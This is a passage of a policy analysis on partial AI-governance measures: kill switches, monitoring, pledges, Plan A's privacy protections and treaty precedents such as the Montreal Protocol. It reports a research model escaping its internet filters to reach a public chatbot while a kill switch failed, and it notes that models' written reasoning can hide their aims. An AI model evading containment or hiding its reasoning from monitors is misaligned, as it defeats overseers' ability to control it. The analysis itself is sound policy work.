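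But officials restricted those models with the modest testing capacity they already had. Better tests might have given them better reasons for the restrictions without giving them new powers. Secrecy is the greater problem. The executive order does not publicly define the models it covers, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat companies equally. Marsh suggests a joint committee of Congress with its own expert staff and the power to demand confidential information. This would spread knowledge beyond the president's appointees and help members of both parties notice abuse.

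### How OpenAI learned to stop

A company can respond to what its monitors find only if it can stop a training run quickly. OpenAI had to stop or restrict its work several times in 2026, and its experience shows what a company needs in order to halt.

Immediately after the July attack on Hugging Face, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. On 7 August it decided that its next model, Astra, might have hacking abilities at the "Critical" level, the highest in its safety policy.

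OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The largest planned run stayed on hold while researchers tested smaller ones. Much of the other work on Astra also waited for more secure computing environments, and safety research moved into them first.

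OpenAI also set a procedure for pausing a run. Its monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert is serious and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the run. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors.

The safeguards failed a month later, on 20 September, when a research model in training found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). During the pause, which lasted until 1 October, the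 company also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quoted the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Beaumont reported that OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. In August it had already tightened the controls that separate its riskier work from the internet, and it was investing in using its own models to test those controls continuously.

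Much of the delay in stopping a run comes before anyone gives the order. Under the limits set in August, an alert and the staff's investigation could together take an hour, even if the switch then worked at once. A faster switch matters most when staff have already decided to stop. It cannot recall messages a model has already sent, and it depends on a monitor noticing the problem. Fortune (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning, one of the things the monitors examine, does not always reveal the model's real aims.

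OpenAI could pause without losing much of the American lead over Chinese developers. Even if all of its development had stopped during both pauses, it would have lost about 25 days, roughly a tenth of the eight months by which IFP thinks American models lead Chinese ones. American competitors were a more immediate threat to OpenAI, and they did not pause. Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

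A company can use the ability to halt without waiting for rivals or giving away anything that would help them. However, developers who believe they can always stop may start runs they would otherwise have considered too risky, and events in September showed that a switch can fail when they need it. Regular drills would reveal such faults earlier.

Some members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August. If the government could operate the switch, officials could stop a company that refused to stop itself, but they could also threaten one that had displeased them. A law would keep most of the benefit if it required companies to build and test a switch and required the government to seek a court order in all but the most urgent cases.

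### The Plan A authors' short list

Plan A has a companion "incremental AI policy wishlist" for governments that are not ready for the whole plan. Kokotajlo gives chip tracking and whistleblower protection as examples of such separate steps. The most distinctive item on the wishlist would limit the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it releases.

Such a gap lets a company build better AI using AI that nobody outside the company can examine. IFP warns that a growing gap could also give a few companies great economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. If everyone has access to models nearly as capable as the developer's own, the public can see what capabilities are coming, and defenders can use similar tools.

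Even a critic who fears Plan A's surveillance supports this item, writing in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that more equal access would help people understand AI and spread its benefits. The idea therefore appeals to people who worry about who would control AI, as well as to those who fear losing control of it.

Whether a limit on the gap between internal use and release is robust depends on how companies comply. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for six months before selling it, and a law cuts this to three. The company could release the model three months earlier, perhaps before its safeguards are ready, which would also let Chinese developers distil a better model sooner. Or it could keep its release date and start using the model internally three months later. That would slow its research and make the rule a mild form of the limit on older models that Lifland and colleagues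 propose.

A poorly written rule would also penalise caution. When Anthropic paused the general release of new models in November, it risked widening the gap between its internal and public models, because it could keep improving the ones it used internally. A law should therefore let a company that delays a release for safety reasons comply by also restricting its own use of the model. Legislators could begin by making companies report the size of the gap to a regulator, which would give rivals little help and would not force anyone to release a model early.

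## Which components survive bargaining, and whether the rest follow

Kokotajlo's team chose the items on its wishlist for their effect on safety. Legislators and diplomats also consider what a measure costs, who will object and what they themselves gain from it, so these factors help determine which parts of the full plan they adopt.

Suppose a plan has two components, disclosure and a limit on training, and the adoption of one doesn't affect the chance of adopting the other. If each had an even chance, a limit without disclosure would be as likely as any other outcome. But disclosure is popular and imposes little burden, while a limit imposes a large one. If their chances are 90% and 20%, there is a 72% chance of disclosure alone, an 18% chance of both and a 2% chance of a limit alone. So a planner should study the few combinations that are politically likely, rather than the average of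 all 126.

This is partly reassuring, because a strict limit that nobody can verify is dangerous but also hard to pass. Measures that appeal to people in power for other reasons are a greater worry. A chip register or a veto over new models gives officials leverage whether or not it makes AI safer, and the safeguards against misusing that leverage restrain the same officials who decide whether to keep them.

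In California, cost affected which requirements survived. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the rules on publishing safety plans, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers but dropped the shutdown and audit requirements.

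### Plan A's privacy protections

To limit what governments could learn from its monitoring equipment, Plan A includes "zero data retention", under which companies do not store customers' questions or the answers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists the limits on this protection:

| Protection | Maximum compute, in H100-equivalents | Share if every category is full |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
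| Probabilistic zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
| None | 100 billion | 99.9% |

The guarantee would cover a larger share of chips in the early years, when there are fewer of them, and about one in a million by the time the economy ran on AI.

The critic calls even this protection "completely detachable" and expects governments to drop it. Plan A has an elaborate arrangement to keep countries in the deal, the mutual destruction of compute, but nothing similar to make them respect privacy. No other component depends on privacy. Inspectors could count chips and enforce a capability ceiling just as well if governments kept a copy of every conversation, and the copies might help inspectors find forbidden research.

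A commenter on the critique generalises the point, arguing that for any plan that avoids concentrating power, there is an otherwise identical plan that gives more power to whoever carries it out. The governments and companies in charge would always do better to choose the second plan. China, for instance, has no obvious reason to insist on Plan A with privacy protections rather than without them.

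One of the plan's authors replied that the other plans carry the same danger, since a government could drop the privacy rules under any of them. The author thinks surveillance could be worse under Plans B, C and D. Plan A would at least leave more companies and countries with advanced AI, and let the public see how developers train it. The author concedes that Plan S, the shutdown option, might be less frightening in this respect, and adds that Plan A would still work with much more private computing and without its ban on publishing the weights of advanced models.

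This reply defends Plan A well against its rivals, but less well against the baseline. Commenters disagreed about how much privacy people have now. One pointed out that the American government could already, in theory, watch any conversation with a model on a large company's servers. Another answered that the government has to demand records from a company and give a reason, and that direct access to the hardware would remove that step. A company that wants more privacy today can also run an open-weight model on its own machines. If governments kept Plan A's monitoring and dropped its protections, people would lose both safeguards.

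The protection would be harder to drop if somebody powerful needed it. One commenter expects European governments to use European AI for state secrets, and so to audit one another to make sure nobody is listening. Companies that could not compete on capability might also compete on privacy. The critic doubts that governments would extend such a service to foreign citizens. Still, a rule that protects both ministers' and ordinary customers' conversations on the same machines is more likely to survive than one that protects only customers.

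### No procedure for disputes

Other components are missing because the parties could not agree on them. Plan A, for example, has no procedure for deciding which methods to allow. When American regulators want to ban a Chinese company's method for letting AI systems learn on the job, the American and Chinese presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. More generally, Plan A predicts that governments will ban whatever most countries consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

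The critic argues that governments sign agreements to escape this kind of contest. The World Trade Organization, for example, has procedures meant to produce different results from a plain trial of strength. Few leaders would put their economy at a rival's mercy without knowing what steps would come before destruction. The signal for destruction would also be unclear, because radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous, and those experts disagree. A country that depended less on AI chips might also be tempted to trigger the destruction just to weaken its rival.

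The omission may be hard to repair. If only the United States and China vote, they can deadlock, and neither is likely to give other countries the deciding vote. Astral Codex Ten describes those countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". The Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better proposal. The author thinks that even published research plus mutual destruction of compute, with governments improvising a response to each dispute, would be a significant improvement on the present.

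History gives some support to both sides. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could privately raise doubts about compliance with their arms treaties. The commission had no deciding vote. It resolved some disputes in the 1970s but could not settle a later one over a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. A formal court can fail too. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

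A default rule might work better than a voting system. If every new training method stayed forbidden until both governments approved it, the Chinese company would have to wait while officials argued, and nobody would need to make threats to preserve the status quo. Either government could abuse its veto for commercial reasons, but neither could outvote the other, which makes the rule easier for both to accept.

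### What companies and governments accepted

What people asked for in the autumn of 2026 can be compared directly with what they got. On 12 September, Amodei published the three-step proposal for pacing AI. Nine days later, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal, reproduced in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Two agreements followed: the White House pledge of 29 September and the Paris Call of 9 November.

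| Request | What the parties accepted |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Outside evaluation, in broad terms (White House) |
| Limits on the rate of progress | Nothing in either agreement |
| Mandatory testing before release | Independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" (Paris) |
| Shared reporting of serious incidents | A general commitment to share information (Paris) |
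| Exploring an international institution for standards and verification | Cooperation through existing networks (Paris) |

The White House pledge, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", makes each company responsible for its own technology. Companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give an internal team the power to check that the controls work (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*). The pledge also calls for a board-level committee to review reports on those controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

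The companies kept the parts they could carry out themselves and conceded little beyond what they had already offered. The omission of any limit on speed is unsurprising, since several of the signatories compete directly and the White House did not want to lose the American lead over China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, although OpenAI had postponed its offering.

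Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the September document, which asked for mandatory testing, and the November declaration in Paris, which accepted testing where appropriate. This is the best evidence from Paris that bargaining affects which components survive. The countries' leaders may not have changed their minds, since in September they were listing requests, whereas in November they needed companies to sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta still did not sign the softer text, although the American treasury secretary took part in the talks. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth.

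Some commitments in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) are firmer. Developers agreed to build mechanisms to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. These measures impose little burden and help even without an agreement between rivals, so the measures that survived bargaining here were also sensible to adopt alone. However, the declaration sets no dates for its commitments and lets companies decide when to use the shutdown mechanisms.

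A measure can also survive because it favours large companies. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, arguing that Amodei's legislative proposals favour them by imposing fixed costs that big companies can absorb and makers of small custom models cannot. Amodei's five principles would apply only at or near the frontier, so most makers of small models would be exempt. But a new competitor approaching the frontier would face those costs just as it began to threaten the leaders. Legislators could reduce the leaders' advantage by paying for the evaluations with a levy on the largest developers.

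### A narrower ban

Politicians can also select a component on purpose. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

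Casar's choice is unusual because it keeps a difficult part of the plan. ABC News reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements between rival governments by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest, followed by shared testing before release and then a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Negotiators who start with the easiest agreements could reach several without affecting the speed of development. Casar would start with recursive self-improvement, which could set off an intelligence explosion, although a domestic law avoids the hardest problem, getting China to agree.

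The narrower ban would still need other components. According to Parekh, AI already does most of the work of AI research under human supervision, so Congress would have to define how much automation is too much. Inspectors would then have to see how companies use their models internally. Without those inspections, the ban would constrain only honest companies. A partial plan therefore has to include whatever its chosen components depend on.

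### Stepping stones and substitutes

Supporters of weak first steps usually expect them to lead to stronger ones. Evaluators gain experience, officials learn what to regulate, and companies that have already paid to comply may want their rivals to do the same. Opponents worry that a weak measure reduces the political will for stronger ones, because voters believe the problem has been dealt with and politicians move on.

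A short calculation shows why this disagreement can matter more than the direct effect of the first step. Let v be the value that the step adds by itself and w the value that a stronger measure would add later. If the chance of the stronger measure is p₀ without the step and p₁ with it, the step is worth taking when

v + p₁w > p₀w

or, rearranged, when p₀ − p₁ is less than v/w. Suppose that the stronger measure is worth 30 points, the same as the gain from the crude slowdown in the earlier estimates, and has a 20% chance if nobody takes a first step.

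| Value of the step itself | Chance of the stronger measure after it | Total expected gain | Gain without the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 8.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 20% | 7 | 6 |
| 1 | 15% | 5.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 15% | 9.5 | 6 |

A step worth one point is a mistake if it lowers the chance of the stronger measure by more than about three percentage points, while a step worth five points is still beneficial overall if it lowers that chance by nearly 17 percentage points. Symbolic measures therefore need a better political justification than useful ones.

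The events after the September pledge fit both views. VandeHei and Allen note that by the start of December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Duball describes the pledge as a stopgap for legislation that Trump continued to oppose, so the pledge seems to have substituted for a law. But Congress was already deadlocked, so it may not have passed a law even without the pledge.

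The leading companies that signed the pledge also seem to have wanted further measures. On 30 November, Amodei asked for binding rules, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. These requests do not show that the pledge made a law more likely, because Amodei had asked for government action before signing it.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known example of a modest agreement that grew is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments then tightened it repeatedly:

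| Year | Main change for industrial countries |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Halve CFC use by 1998; freeze use of halons, a related group of chemicals |
| 1990 | End use of CFCs and most uses of halons by 2000 |
| 1992 | End use of CFCs by 1996 and halons by 1994; add limits on HCFCs, a common replacement |
| 2007 | Speed up the end of HCFCs |
| 2016 | Begin to reduce HFCs, later replacements that warm the climate |

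The treaty's design made this easier. Governments have to reassess the limits at least every four years, using reports from panels of experts. If they can't reach consensus, a qualified majority can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without new ratification. Members restrict trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. In 1990, members created a fund to help developing countries pay for meeting the limits.

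Other causes helped. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and stronger evidence that CFCs were responsible arrived soon after the treaty. The largest producer, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made most of the early cuts voluntarily. That explanation is less persuasive for the later limits, which covered many more countries and chemicals.

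An earlier step against CFCs had a different result. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, which cut pollution but did not lead smoothly to the 1987 treaty. Public concern faded, other uses kept growing, and DuPont set aside much of its research into substitutes in the early 1980s. The contrast suggests that a first step is more likely to grow if it includes a procedure for expanding it, although the new scientific evidence is another difference between the two cases.

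Limits on AI are harder to tighten than limits on CFCs in one respect. A chemical company that stopped selling one refrigerant could sell another, but an AI company that stops building more capable models may lose customers to a rival that continues, even though it can still sell its existing models. On the other hand, a few companies control the supply of advanced chips, just as a few producers made most of the world's CFCs.

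Nuclear testing provides a less encouraging precedent. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, because they could not agree on inspections for a complete ban. The treaty removed most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, and with it much of the pressure for a complete ban. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments did not agree on the text of a complete ban until 1996, and that treaty has never come into force. But a complete ban was not achievable in 1963, so the partial one may not have delayed it, and reducing fallout was worthwhile in itself.

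### Experiments on a carbon tax

Historical cases cannot show what would have happened without the first step, but experiments can test part of the question. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein ran six experiments on whether a mild measure reduces support for a stronger one. The mild measure enrolled households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out, and the stronger one was a carbon tax. Some participants considered only the tax, while others considered both measures.

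Support for the tax was lower when the mild measure was also available, even though participants could choose both. The result also held in an experiment with people involved in policymaking. Hagmann and colleagues suggest that the mild measure offered false hope of solving the problem without much cost. When they told participants how little the mild measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, the effect disappeared and support for the mild measure did not fall.

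Seth Werfel found a related result in surveys in Japan, reported in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017). People who first reported the steps they were taking to save energy were less willing to support a carbon tax. In both cases, a feeling of progress seems to have weakened support for a more expensive policy.

The experiments are good evidence that substitution can happen, because participants were randomly assigned to see the mild measure or not. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect is in politics. Participants gave their views soon after reading about the options, whereas a real first step can create supporters over several years. Legislation also depends on party leaders and lobbying, so a fall in public support need not reduce the chance of a law passing by the same amount. A disaster can also quickly revive interest in a problem that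 people thought was under control.

### Designing a first step

Legislators can borrow the Montreal Protocol's scheduled reviews, but AI advances too quickly for four-year intervals, so six months would be more suitable. The reviewers also need the power to make changes. Otherwise, companies and governments can welcome each report without acting on it.

A trigger can make the change automatic. The leaders who signed the September appeal wanted an institution able to convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. A trigger that only convenes a meeting is weak, because the states may not agree on what to do. A stronger trigger would impose a limit at the threshold unless the states voted to remove it. Similarly, a cap on training compute could fall each year by default to offset better training methods. Independent evaluators would have to test whether a model had crossed the threshold,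 since a company close to it would have an incentive to make its model look less capable.

Triggers also prepare governments for a crisis. Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, when people turn to whatever plans are ready. The pledge of September 2026 shows that having a plan ready is not enough. Plan A had been public since July, and an alarming attack had occurred, but the White House and the companies chose a single page of voluntary commitments. If a trigger were already in law, governments would have less to decide during a crisis.

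Expiry dates work best on powers that officials want to keep. After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, Congress gave the American government broader surveillance powers, some of them temporary, and renewed the temporary ones several times. In 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting telephone records in bulk, the approaching expiry helped reformers win a law that ended the practice. An expiry date on AI inspectors' access to customers' conversations would give reformers similar chances to restore a missing privacy rule.

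An expiry date can also end a protection that powerful groups dislike. The US Congress banned many semi-automatic assault weapons in 1994, but the ban expired after ten years and Congress did not renew it. A limit on AI training could end the same way, when developers have a stock of unused chips ready for training. It would be safer to keep the limit until evaluators confirm that developers have met stated safety conditions.

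Negotiators can make a protection harder to drop by tying it to something governments want. For example, a law could suspend inspectors' access whenever an independent auditor cannot confirm that the privacy rules are working. A treaty can also bar countries from rejecting particular clauses when they join, as the Montreal Protocol does. With either device, powerful governments could still break the rules together, but they would have to do it openly.

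A first step should also avoid blocking other steps. In 2025 some American politicians tried to stop states from regulating AI while offering no federal rules instead. Mowshowitz calls that absurd and would now accept only the narrowest restrictions on state laws, limited to matters that a federal law already covers. A weak federal law that prevented stronger state laws would be a substitute for them by design, whatever its effect on public opinion.

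Finally, people who introduce a weak measure should say how much they expect it to do. Mark Zuckerberg described the White House pledge as "a start", while Trump's praise for the industry's "tremendous self-policing" could leave listeners thinking the problem was mostly solved. A law imposing a 60-day wait between generations of AI could come with an official estimate of the total delay, such as Gould and Bostock's 126 days. The carbon tax experiments suggest that being frank about a weak measure's expected effect need not reduce support for it.
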